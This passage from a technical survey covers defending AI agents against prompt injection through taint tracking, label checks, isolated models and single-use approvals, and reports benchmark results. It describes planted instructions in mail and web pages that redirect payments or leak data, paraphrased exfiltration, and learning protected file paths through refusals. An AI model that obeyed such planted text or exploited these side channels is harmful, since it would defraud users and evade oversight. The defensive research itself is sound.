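For the directory payment, the assistant took the supplier's name from the mail and passed it to `find_supplier`. Under step 1 of the procedure, a result inherits the labels of its arguments, so even the account the directory returns is untrusted. The payment goes through only if the owner declares that the directory's answers are trusted no matter who supplied the name. A stranger could then influence which supplier gets paid but could not introduce a new account. Fan and colleagues allow such a declaration by letting each tool's description set the trust level of its results in advance.

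A tool call needs its own label even when its arguments are labeled. An attacker might persuade an agent to call a dangerous tool using only trusted constants as arguments, and Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee. Microsoft's format for tool calls can hold both labels. In its example of a message to a chat channel, the call as a whole is labeled untrusted and public, while the text is labeled trusted and readable by only two people.

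### Label creep

Each result the model reads can add secrecy to the session label *L* or remove trust from it, and the join never undoes either change. Restrictions therefore accumulate until the agent can no longer do useful work, a problem known as label creep. For example, if the assistant reads the payroll file for the owner and then a customer's question about opening hours, *L* becomes private and untrusted, and the monitor refuses a reply that contains only the opening hours. An assistant that handles both private files and outside mail would reach this state early on most working days.

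Sabelfeld and Myers explain why a monitor can't safely lower the label once a program has finished with a secret. If a program changes a variable only when a secret number is odd, an unchanged variable reveals that the number is even. A monitor that watches one run detects no assignment when the number is even, so it has nothing to label. Keeping the label high for the rest of the run is safe, but they judged that this made run-time labelling too restrictive for general use. Their remedy was to analyse the program before it runs, because a compiler can examine the branches that a particular run doesn't take. A model generates an agent's next call, so there is no program text to analyse in advance.

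Dividing the work among several agents slows label creep, because each agent has its own context and its own label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 interdependent tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and distributed the calls among agents. An agent's label rose when the agent made a sensitive call or received or passed on sensitive context, and the label never fell. They measured the share of calls that were sensitive or ran under a sensitive label.

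That share depended on which agents could talk to each other. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised it by about 5 percentage points over an ideal arrangement with only the direct links the task needed. Connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about 3 points, and linking every agent to every other did as well as the ideal. Adding agents also lowered the share, but it creates more links for somebody to monitor. Linking every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents lowered the share in every arrangement.

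Even the ideal arrangement did not eliminate the problem, because calls that depend on sensitive results must still carry those results' labels. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need some way to lower labels. Their measure overstates the harm in one respect, because it counts every call under a sensitive label as a loss, while the office's rule would refuse only some of those calls.

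### Keeping data out of the model's view

The session label rises only when the model reads something, so one remedy is to keep the model from reading content that would raise it. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, the control program checks each tool result before the model sees it. If part of the result would raise *L*, the program stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague the text of three emails in a chat message. The model can propose `send_message` with the variable as the text, and the program inserts the emails when it makes the call. The model chose the tool and the recipient without reading any untrusted text, so both remain trusted.

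To summarize the mail, the program passes the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. The summary goes into another variable and keeps the untrusted label. An instruction planted in the mail can still spoil the summary, for example by making the isolated model return an empty one, but it can't choose the recipient.

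This remedy depends on the program that stores and substitutes the variables, and on the isolated model having no access to tools. The recipient must still handle the text with care, because it remains untrusted. The remedy works only when the agent can plan its calls without knowing what the data contains. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry only if some email requests a meeting, the agent has to learn whether one does.

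FIDES handles that case by extracting a typed field. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only true or false, which the program enforces while the model generates its answer. The main model sees that one bit and decides whether to create the entry, and a second variable carries the date and participants directly into the calendar tool. The answer's label records its type, so a rule can accept an untrusted true or false where it would refuse untrusted free text. An answer chosen from a fixed list works the same way. The office assistant could have the isolated model pick the supplier from the names in the directory, which would leave an attacker no room to write instructions to the main model.

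The attacker may still determine the answer, so the owner must trust that the type is narrow enough and that a wrong answer would do no great harm. An account number could hardly carry an instruction, yet it is all an attacker needs to redirect a payment. Limiting each answer also does not by itself limit the total information, because twenty true-or-false answers from the same mail can take about a million different combinations.

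### Endorsement and declassification

The remaining remedies are deliberate exceptions to the rule that labels only move up. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification releases selected secret data. The owner makes an endorsement by deciding to rely on the supplier directory even when the supplier's name came from a stranger.

An endorsement is safer when it is narrow. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, a trusted procedure issues a certificate that specifies which requirement it waives, which argument roles it covers and how much trust it can confer. The value keeps the record of its original sources, and the certificate is not valid for other roles. For example, a certificate that lets an agent use a web address from an email as the subject of a report would not let the agent send data to that address.

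The whole guarantee then depends on the endorsing procedure. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document trusted if a prompt injection detector finds nothing in it. Any attack the detector misses would then count as trusted. Digital signatures provide better evidence of who wrote something, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature establishes origin, not safety. Mail sent from a supplier's hijacked account can still carry a valid signature. A person can also endorse a value by approving the call that uses it, but the system then relies on that person's attention.

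Declassification raises the same question about secrets. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that must send the public fields of a private report to Alice. A tool called Sanitize copies the approved fields, and the monitor labels its output public while the original stays confidential. Secrecy depends entirely on Sanitize copying the right fields, because changing a label removes nothing from the text. If Sanitize copied a salary column by mistake, the monitor would let the agent send it to Alice.

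The monitor also has to check that the right text went through the right tool. A rule that accepts any public body would let the agent send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report, so Shivakumar and colleagues required the body to come from Sanitize. The agent could still run Sanitize on text from an attacker and send the result, so they also required the input to Sanitize to come from the report.

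Robust declassification is the principle that secrets may be released only if untrusted data could not have influenced the decision to release them. The mail part of the office's rule is a version of this principle, because once the assistant has read a stranger's mail, the monitor can't tell whether the user or the stranger prompted the assistant to send a private file. Microsoft's sample rule for chat messages allows any message that the agent composes in a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it allows the message if everyone in the channel may already read the content, and otherwise a person must approve it.

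Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a rule that permits the release of some digits of a credit card number with a purchase but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them asks for different digits with each purchase and eventually has the whole number. Every release has the permitted form, so to detect the attack the monitor would also have to remember which digits it had already released.

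## What taint-tracking systems achieve and what they cost

A monitor that refuses calls because of their labels can stop an attack, but it can also block the user's work. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

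Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 and that Tiffany and colleagues used to test their tool lists. It contains 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks and 36 attackers' goals. The messaging tasks use a simulated version of the chat program Slack. In a security test, the benchmark hides an instruction to pursue one of the attackers' goals in data that the agent reads while working on a user's task. Short programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both.

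AgentDojo attack scores from 2025 are now out of date. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) excluded the benchmark from their tests in *APPA* because frontier models resisted its planted instructions without any defence. They add that its tasks are short and have a single final goal, so it rarely tests whether an agent can keep working after reading something untrusted. AgentDojo therefore probably understates label creep.

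### FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables and applies two rules to the model's tool calls. A tool with serious consequences runs only if the model proposed the call in a trusted context. A tool that sends information runs only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

They also ran a basic agent, whose model sees every result, and tested both agents with the label checks on and off. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack column leaves out cases the benchmark scored incorrectly, such as attacks counted as successes although the monitor had blocked them. The other columns give the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

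| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

They also tested Tool Filter, which has the model choose a fresh allowlist of tools for each task. It let 20 attacks through, about as many as FIDES did without checks. Only the label checks reduced successful attacks on the basic agent and FIDES to zero.

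Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent, but both agents in that comparison have checks. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks completed 50%. Hiding data lowered completion by 24 percentage points before any check refused a call, and the checks lowered it by about 11 more. The paper's introduction puts the loss from hiding data at 6.3%, but its results tables contradict this.

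Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that tainted the session. With o1, which handled variables better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Newer models should reduce this part of the loss.

The rest of the loss comes from the rules. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, but once the agent has read the file, the monitor refuses the payment. Hiding data from the agent can also help it complete a task. One user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. FIDES allowed the change because the agent had never read the payment's untrusted description.

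The zero in the attack column shows only that the checks work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a firm doesn't know in advance where an attacker will plant text. If the firm labelled more data untrusted to be safe, its agent would complete fewer tasks.

### CaMeL and plans made in advance

FIDES determines at each step what the model may see. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), CaMeL derives the sequence of actions and the permitted data flows between them from the user's request alone. What the agent reads later can't change the plan, and capabilities restrict where data may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes this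 design as isolating control flow from data flow.

Suppose the owner of the office assistant asks it to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The plan might be to read the supplier's mail, extract the amount, look up the account and pay. If the mail also contains an instruction to send out the financial report, no step in the plan carries it out. The mail can still supply a false amount, so the monitor has to check the data as well as the plan.

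This design requires developers to build the agent differently, whereas a monitor at the tool boundary can protect an ordinary agent. The design also has trouble with tasks whose steps nobody can know in advance, such as carrying out a to-do list that arrives by email.

*SPA* (2026) measures what label checks add to an agent that plans first. On AgentDojo, its best configuration without label checks completed 53.0% of tasks, and attackers succeeded in four of 949 runs, all involving the same banking task. Label checks stopped those four attacks but reduced task completion to 29.0%. The checks ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because it passed untrusted output to a tool that required trusted arguments. Planning first had already prevented nearly all the attacks in this benchmark. Label checks might be worth more against attackers who target the values in a plan rather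 than its steps.

### RTBAS

Another way to reduce lost work is to ask the user about a call instead of refusing it. OpenAI's GPTs asked users to confirm every tool call. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *RTBAS* that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thought or abandon the system. RTBAS asks the user only when a call's labels don't satisfy the policy.

The system reduces the number of questions by limiting what the model reads. Before each step, a screener selects the relevant parts of the history, and the program blanks out the rest. The next call carries only the labels of the parts that remain, as in the method of Siddiqui and others. If the screener removes something useful, the agent may fail at its task, but the removed text can't influence the call.

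Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges relevance, so it reads the attacker's text while choosing. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects a model's output. They computed the scores with a small open model, OPT-125m, on records of agents running on GPT-4o and Claude. Irrelevant data mostly scored below 0.2, but so did 14% of the relevant data for GPT-4o and 44% for Claude. A simple cutoff would therefore discard much of what the agent needs. The selection takes one parallel pass, while they estimate that the method of Siddiqui and others needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of labels.

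On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke the policy and lost about 2% of utility under attack. This looks far better than FIDES, partly because RTBAS lets the user confirm a call that FIDES would refuse. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The website has to determine what the agent buys, so no label can show that the purchase is safe. RTBAS asks the user to confirm it, and the user's attention is then the only protection against a tampered shopping list.

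### APPA

When FIDES or RTBAS refuses a call, the agent must work out how to proceed or wait for a person. APPA (Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra; Kravchenko et al., 2026) shows the agent how it could make the call acceptable.

APPA checks each call twice. Before the call, the monitor works out what the session label would be afterwards. This matters for a tool that reads and sends in one step, such as one that adds a confidential ledger to a packet of documents and mails it out. If the monitor checked only the current label, it would allow the call and detect the ledger only after the packet had gone. The monitor then checks the result before it reaches the model, in case the tool returned something more sensitive than its description indicated.

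If the first check fails, APPA searches for steps that would allow the call. The agent may need to complete an earlier step, get approval for this exact call, or pass the data through a registered tool that removes the sensitive parts. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a session is too untrusted for a tool, or holds secrets that the recipients may not see, reading more data cannot fix the problem, because labels only become stricter.

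The remaining option is to do the risky reading in a disposable branch. The agent starts a copy of itself with the same conversation and label, and specifies the form of the answer in advance, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list. The copy reads the untrusted page and returns its answer in that form, and the program discards the rest of the copy's conversation. A hijacked copy can still choose the wrong severity, so the owner has to decide whether to trust the answer. Discarding the conversation also does not undo any mail the copy has sent.

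Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacking and data theft, none of 720 attacks succeeded and utility was 64.2% to 76.7%. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 longer office scenarios, none of 600 attacks succeeded and utility was 87% to 91%. Agents without enforcement completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the Bench-Corp tasks, only a few points more, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, utility fell to 35.0% when the researchers removed the suggested remedies and to 56.5% when they removed the branches, though no attacks succeeded in either case.

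Bench-Corp was a favourable test for APPA because its scenarios exercise the prerequisites, approvals and recovery that APPA was built to handle. Kravchenko and colleagues also ran two FIDES configurations of their own, which completed 36% to 46% of these tasks and let through 26% to 35% of attacks. Those configurations didn't encode many of the scenarios' rules, so the results are weak evidence of what FIDES could do. On AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek and ordinary prompts, the simpler FIDES configuration scored higher than APPA, 72.5% to 64.2%. The whole difference came from memory tasks, where that configuration didn't check what passed from stored memory to the user. It let through 103 of 150 memory attacks when prompts encouraged the agent to obey planted instructions.

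### Refusing combinations of tools in advance

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system, developed at Microsoft, that applies the labels to tools before the agent starts work. The system gives each tool a policy that states how sensitive the tool's data may be (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether the tool sends data outside, and which security controls apply. When an agent requests a set of tools, called a chain, the system combines their policies by taking the strictest value of each item, and refuses the chain if the result is contradictory.

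The system has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data that any tool in the chain handles. Taint mode drops this requirement and lets the sensitivity level follow the data. Both modes refuse any chain that joins a tool for confidential data with a tool that sends data outside. The researchers applied each mode to every pair and triple of the 16 policies that govern their 32 tools:

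| Combinations tested | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 triples of policies | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

These figures count possible combinations, including ones users don't need, so they don't measure lost work. The tool catalogue gives a better idea of that loss. In clearance mode, a coding agent could not edit files and run shell commands in the same session, because the editor is classed as confidential and the shell as restricted. It also could not read files and keep a to-do list. Taint mode permits both combinations, but neither mode lets an agent read files and search the web in one session. In either mode, the mail-sending tool cannot be combined with any tool under a different policy, so the office assistant could not start work.

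Like any rule without memory, this first stage can't distinguish sending a message before reading a secret from sending it afterwards, so it forbids combining the two actions. A second stage follows the data the agent reads, and three worked scenarios demonstrate it. In one, the monitor lets an agent read public documents and prices. When the agent then queries salary data and tries to upload a file, the monitor blocks the upload and ends the session.

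Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that leaking data is a worse mistake than blocking legitimate work. An administrator can find and correct the policy that blocked the work, since the system reports which control caused each refusal, but nobody can undo a leak. They suggest dividing long workflows into shorter chains. This is safe only if each later chain starts at the sensitivity level of the data it receives from the one before. Their algorithm can enforce this if someone supplies that level.

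### Influence that survives a rewrite

Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES covers data that flows directly from one call to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines influence that is harder to see. In one example, a web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in an analyst's language. The report contains the patient's diagnosis but none of the note's original sentences, so a tracker that looks for copied text finds nothing. A session label does cover the report, but it also covers every other report written after the agent read that page, so it doesn't distinguish the leak from ordinary research.

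In a second example, an email posing as a policy update tells the agent to forward messages to an outside address. The agent then forwards an ordinary customer message. That message contains nothing from the policy email, but the agent wouldn't have forwarded it without that email.

NeuroTaint looks for both kinds of influence in the log of a finished run. For each sensitive call, it searches the arguments for a marker it inserted into the untrusted source, then for shared text, and then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

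Cai and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios for 20 agent frameworks, half of them with genuine influence, and ran the agents on GPT-4.1-mini. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 genuine cases and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, which is little better than guessing. FIDES never raised an alarm on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, so part of the gap may come from how they set it up. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark with different labels, the two systems scored almost the same.

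Most of NeuroTaint's misses came after the agent had paraphrased the source several times. Most of its false alarms were outputs that resembled the source only because both were about the same subject. Since it works after the run, it can show an owner which email led to a payment but can't stop the payment. Stronger models prevented some of the influence. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 94% to 55%, partly because fewer attacks reached a sensitive call.

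### What a refusal reveals

A refusal returns no data for ordinary taint tracking to label, but the agent can still tell others that the monitor refused. In Chinaei's example, a planted instruction tells an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, the file where Linux systems store hashed passwords. The monitor refuses, and the agent then emails the attacker "shadow file exists". An attacker could map what a company protects by having the agent try many files and report which requests fail.

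Chinaei's remedy, the Agentic Reference Monitor, keeps a graph of calls, results and refusals. It links each refusal to the agent's next call and blocks that call, because the refusal may have influenced it. The graph also records separate trust levels for different fields of a result and follows untrusted data through intermediate tools. In three hand-built scenarios, one for each of these abilities, the monitor blocked all three attacks, which a deliberately simple tracker missed, and each check took under a millisecond.

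The test didn't involve a language model or measure how often the monitor blocks harmless calls, and this rule could block many. An agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else, as FIDES and APPA assume it will, but this rule blocks the next attempt too. Taken literally, the published algorithm also records the second refusal and links it to the third call, so a single refusal could block the rest of the session. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block harmless calls and that an attacker may evade it by waiting a few steps before sending the information.

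A monitor can reduce this leak with less overhead by making its refusals less informative. In Chinaei's test, the monitor refused because the path matched a protected pattern, and it would have done the same if the file hadn't existed, so the refusal revealed only that the path was protected. Separate "permission denied" and "file not found" errors would also have revealed whether the file existed.

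### Does taint tracking block too much?

The main objection to these systems is that people won't keep using a safeguard that blocks so much of their work. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES with GPT-4o and the plan-first agent in *SPA* each lost at least two-fifths of the tasks they could complete without labels. APPA's results on Bench-Corp and several other recent studies are evidence against this objection.

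*Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs of a model call flow into its output and keeps only the labels of those inputs. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of seven rival methods, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. With a rule like that of FIDES, which blocks any call with side effects that carries an untrusted label, it blocked all 34 attack calls. The sample is small, so a method that missed 8% of such calls would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 34. Dropping a label based on an estimate also gives a weaker guarantee than always keeping it.

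Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, report that labels can protect secrets while only slightly reducing task completion. Their system, FlowSeal, protects private information held by a personal assistant when outsiders ask for it. It labels records by owner and checks every write or share outside the assistant's model, using a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. Between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked, and the assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best rival defence. The study left out prompt injection, so it doesn't show that labels for untrusted data would reduce task completion as little.

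*Unsafe Only in Combination* presents *CAPSPLIT-IB*, which looks for dangerous combinations, such as untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, and repairs the tool call with the smallest change that makes it safe. Across AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, it cut the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%. It also completed more context-dependent tasks than information-flow defences did. That flexibility lets the remaining 1.18% of attacks succeed, whereas the label checks in FIDES let none through.

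Administrators can also predict some of the loss of utility before they deploy a system. Gregory and colleagues found that this loss correlated with features of the network connecting the agents. The strongest rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the feature and the loss always rank systems in the same order.

Better labels and better models can recover tasks that a monitor blocks by mistake, but some tasks require the agent to obey untrusted text. If a user says "read this file and make the payment it describes", the agent has to take the account from the file. The labels are the same whether or not an attacker has altered the file, so the monitor has to refuse the payment unless somebody vouches for the file or confirms the payment.

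## One-time approvals as permissions that are used up

When the owner confirms a payment that the monitor would otherwise refuse, the monitor has to store that confirmation until the assistant pays. An allowlist is a poor place to store it because looking up an entry doesn't change the entry. That is how the assistant paid the $240 invoice twice. The approval rule needs a permission that disappears when the assistant uses it.

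### Permissions that a proof spends

Computer scientists studied such permissions long before anyone built agents on language models. In some access-control systems, a permission is a credential, which is a digitally signed statement. To open a file or a door, a program collects credentials and uses them as premises in a formal proof that the owner's policy allows the request. In ordinary logic, a proof can use the same premise any number of times, and anyone can copy a signed file, so one signed promise to pay could support any number of purchases.

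Garg, Bauer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Logic of Authorization and Knowledge*, built their system on linear logic, in which a proof must use each premise exactly once. They added a second collection of premises that a proof may reuse. The formula

Γ ; Δ ⟹ *A*

means that *A* follows from using every premise in Δ once and the premises in Γ any number of times, including never. Their example of a premise in Δ is a personal check for $10, which the recipient can cash only once. An allowlist entry belongs in Γ. The owner's approval of the $240 payment belongs in Δ, and once a proof has used it to justify the payment, nothing remains in Δ to justify another.

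A rule can also consume one premise and issue another. In their model of a university, registering for a course consumes a certificate for the number of free seats and issues a certificate for one seat fewer. It also consumes the student's certificates for available credits and for that time slot. Suppose a student has enough credits but no free slot. If the system consumed the seat and credit certificates before it checked the slot, it would get stuck. Nobody could register for that course any more, and the student couldn't register for any other. The system must therefore consume all the certificates together or none.

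Linear logic can describe a permission that is used up, but it can't stop anyone from copying the file that holds it. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, solved this by naming a ratifier in each consumable credential, a server that must approve every use and keeps count. They were equipping a building where people open doors with their phones, and they wanted residents to be able to let somebody into an office once. The phone builds a proof that access is allowed, and a computer at the door checks it.

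The designers had to decide when a credential counts as used. If the door used it up while checking the proof, the same proof would be valid one moment and invalid the next, and nobody could tell whether a proof was valid by examining it. If the phone used up a credential as soon as it tried it in a proof, most credentials would be wasted, because most attempts at a proof fail. In their design, the phone finishes the proof, gets the ratifier's signature, and then sends both to the door. The signature covers the credential, the whole proof and the request, which includes a new number that the door generates each time, so a visitor can't open the door again with a copied signature.

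If a proof depends on several consumable credentials, either all their ratifiers must record the use or none may. Otherwise a bank could take a customer's money for a film after the cinema had run out of seats. Bowers and colleagues ensured this with a contract-signing protocol, in which either every honest party receives all the signatures or nobody does. The number of messages grows with the cube of the number of ratifiers, but they expected a typical proof to need at most two ratifiers.

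In *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning later kept such certificates in a database that the file system checks when someone opens a file, and found that the database added little delay. In both their system and the ratifier, the logic defines what it means to use up a permission, and a program with a stored record enforces that definition.

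### The approval record

An agent's monitor needs a similar record. For the $240 invoice it could store these fields:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | `pay_invoice`, with the invoice number, the account and $240 | The assistant pays a different account or amount |
| Approver | The firm's owner | The monitor accepts an approval from someone with no right to give it |
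| Session | The session in which the owner answered | Another session, which has read a stranger's mail, uses the approval |
| Expiry | Six o'clock this evening | The assistant pays weeks later, after the owner has cancelled the order |
| Uses left | 1 | The assistant pays twice |

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works much like this. It turns the tool's name and arguments into a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes, and stores the digest with the session, the expiry time and the number of uses left. If the assistant then changes the recipient, the digest no longer matches and the monitor asks for a new approval. The monitor creates such a record only when the program that runs the agent reports that the user approved the pending call. A claim in an email or in the model's output that the owner has already agreed has no effect.

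Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of Emily, an employee who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her sign-in shows who she is, but not what the assistant may do for her. When she confirms the request, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. Emily must confirm again for a different dashboard or a higher level of access.

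Under exact matching, a call that differs in a trivial detail looks like a new action. AGATE therefore also keeps a ledger that groups calls by target, such as the file they change or the web address they contact. When an agent contacts the same outside target again with slightly different content, AGATE detects the repeat and prompts for another approval, even if a standing permission covers the call.

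### The check at the moment of use

When the assistant proposes the payment, the monitor does the following:

1. Compute the digest afresh from the call that the assistant is proposing now.
2. Look for an approval with the same digest and session that hasn't expired and has a use left.
3. Apply the other rules, such as the label checks and the budget, since other payments may have used up the budget after the owner approved this one.
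4. In one indivisible step, confirm that the approval still has a use left and subtract it.
5. Run the call, and record its outcome separately.

AGATE subtracts the use only after every other check has passed. A call that fails a label check therefore doesn't use up the owner's approval, just as a failed attempt at a proof didn't use up a credential in Bowers and colleagues' system.

The check and the subtraction have to be one indivisible step. Otherwise, two programs could both read "one use left" before either subtracts, and both would pay. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes how an assistant for an electricity grid's control room prevents this. When a call needs approval, the system creates a single-use token valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. All the system's processes claim tokens in one shared store,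 so if two try to use the same token at once, the second fails. The system also logs the claim and the completed call as separate events, so an auditor can find used approvals whose calls never finished.

This protection extends only to programs that share the same store. An approval can also be a signed receipt that anyone can verify without contacting a server. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification for such receipts, warns that checking a receipt offline can't prove that no other program has already used the approval. Bowers and colleagues needed a ratifier because copied credentials raise the same problem.

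Besides comparing digests, a gateway can make sure that the approved action is the one that runs by keeping its own copy of the call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) that stores the whole call before it asks the user for approval. When the agent comes back, ASU runs the stored copy. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ, ASU refuses.

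The monitor subtracts the use before it runs the call, because the program might crash between the two steps. If it ran the call first, a crash after a payment would leave the approval unused, and the assistant could pay again. Subtracting first means a crash can leave the approval used but no payment made. The assistant then has to ask for permission again, and the way the system handles that second request can undo the protection against paying twice.

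### Semantic replay

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who confirms one transfer of $500. A program called the issuer turns the confirmation into a single-use token, the agent presents the token, and the bank moves the money, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the transfer happened, so it asks for permission to make it again. The issuer records that the first token has been used but not which confirmation it came from, so it issues a new token, and the bank moves another $500. The agent used each token only once, but it made two transfers from a single confirmation.

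Xu and colleagues call an agent's reuse of a user's one-time decision semantic replay. It can happen without an attacker, and a better token wouldn't prevent it. The issuer has to count how often the agent has used the decision, across all the tokens it has issued for it.

Their system, CapLease, stores this record for each decision:

*r* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*, *χ*, *t*₁, *t*₂, *ν*)

Here *σ* identifies the action by its user, operation, full arguments and target. The confirmation event *e* is the specific occasion when the user said yes, and *b* is the number of times the action may run, usually one. The context *χ* contains the program that may carry out the action, the session, the task, and the versions of the policy and the tool description. The approval is valid from *t*₁ to *t*₂, and *ν* is the record's number.

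The ledger accepts only one record for each pair of *σ* and *e*. When the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, both are unchanged, so the ledger returns the existing record and grants nothing new. If the supplier sends an identical invoice next month and the owner approves it, *e* is new, so the ledger creates a second record and the payment goes through, whereas a shallow history would refuse it.

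### From issued to committed

Each permitted use in CapLease goes through three states: issued, prepared and committed. It starts as issued, meaning the agent may use it but hasn't yet. The ledger changes the state to prepared in one indivisible step before the executor, the program that makes the call, contacts the bank. If several programs attempt this step at once, only one succeeds.

At this point the ledger also creates an idempotency key, a repeat number that lets the receiver ignore duplicates:

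*k* = *H*(*ν* ‖ *j* ‖ tool)

*H* computes a digest, *j* is the number of this use, and ‖ joins the parts. The executor sends *k* with the payment. A bank that supports such keys pays the first time it receives a given key and returns the original result for any later request with the same key. Similarly, if the system saves Emily's request but the reply times out, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and creates no second request.

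When the bank's receipt arrives with the same key, the ledger marks the use as committed. If no receipt arrives, the use stays prepared, and CapLease sends the payment again with the same key. The bank then pays if it hasn't already, or repeats its earlier receipt if it has. The owner can withdraw the approval while it is still in the issued state. Once it is prepared, the money may already have moved, so CapLease finishes the payment. CapLease needs the prepared state because its ledger and the bank can't update their records in a single transaction, and a crash can always happen between the two updates.

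With these steps, CapLease bounds three numbers for each approval:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issues ≤ *b*

Issues are the uses the ledger makes available, admissions are the uses that reach the prepared state, and effects are the payments that happen. The first inequality holds only if the bank honours the key. If it doesn't, CapLease still admits the payment only once, but resending it after a lost receipt can move the money twice.

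The guarantee also requires that each yes from the owner produce only one confirmation event. If a retried prompt produces a new *e*, one yes creates two records. The ledger must survive crashes, and nobody may restore it from an old backup, since that would make used approvals valid again. It must also match calls that look different but would do the same thing. Xu and colleagues tested this on 648 pairs of calls, half of them equivalent. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent calls that passed as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same.

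An approval can also multiply when an agent passes it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an agent with permission to buy one item. It hands the task to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one, so together they can buy two. CapLease prevents this by subtracting any use that an agent hands on from the agent's own allowance.

### How often agents ask twice

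Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat a request when they don't know whether the first one worked. They tested agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent call again in 4,036 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. It varied less between model families, from 36% to 44%.

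The 39.8% comes only from runs with an uncertain outcome, so it doesn't measure how often agents repeat ordinary payments. It also counts requests, and an agent that checks its account first may never send one. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services and counted completed duplicates. When only the acknowledgement was lost, the tested frontier models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always looked up what had happened before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

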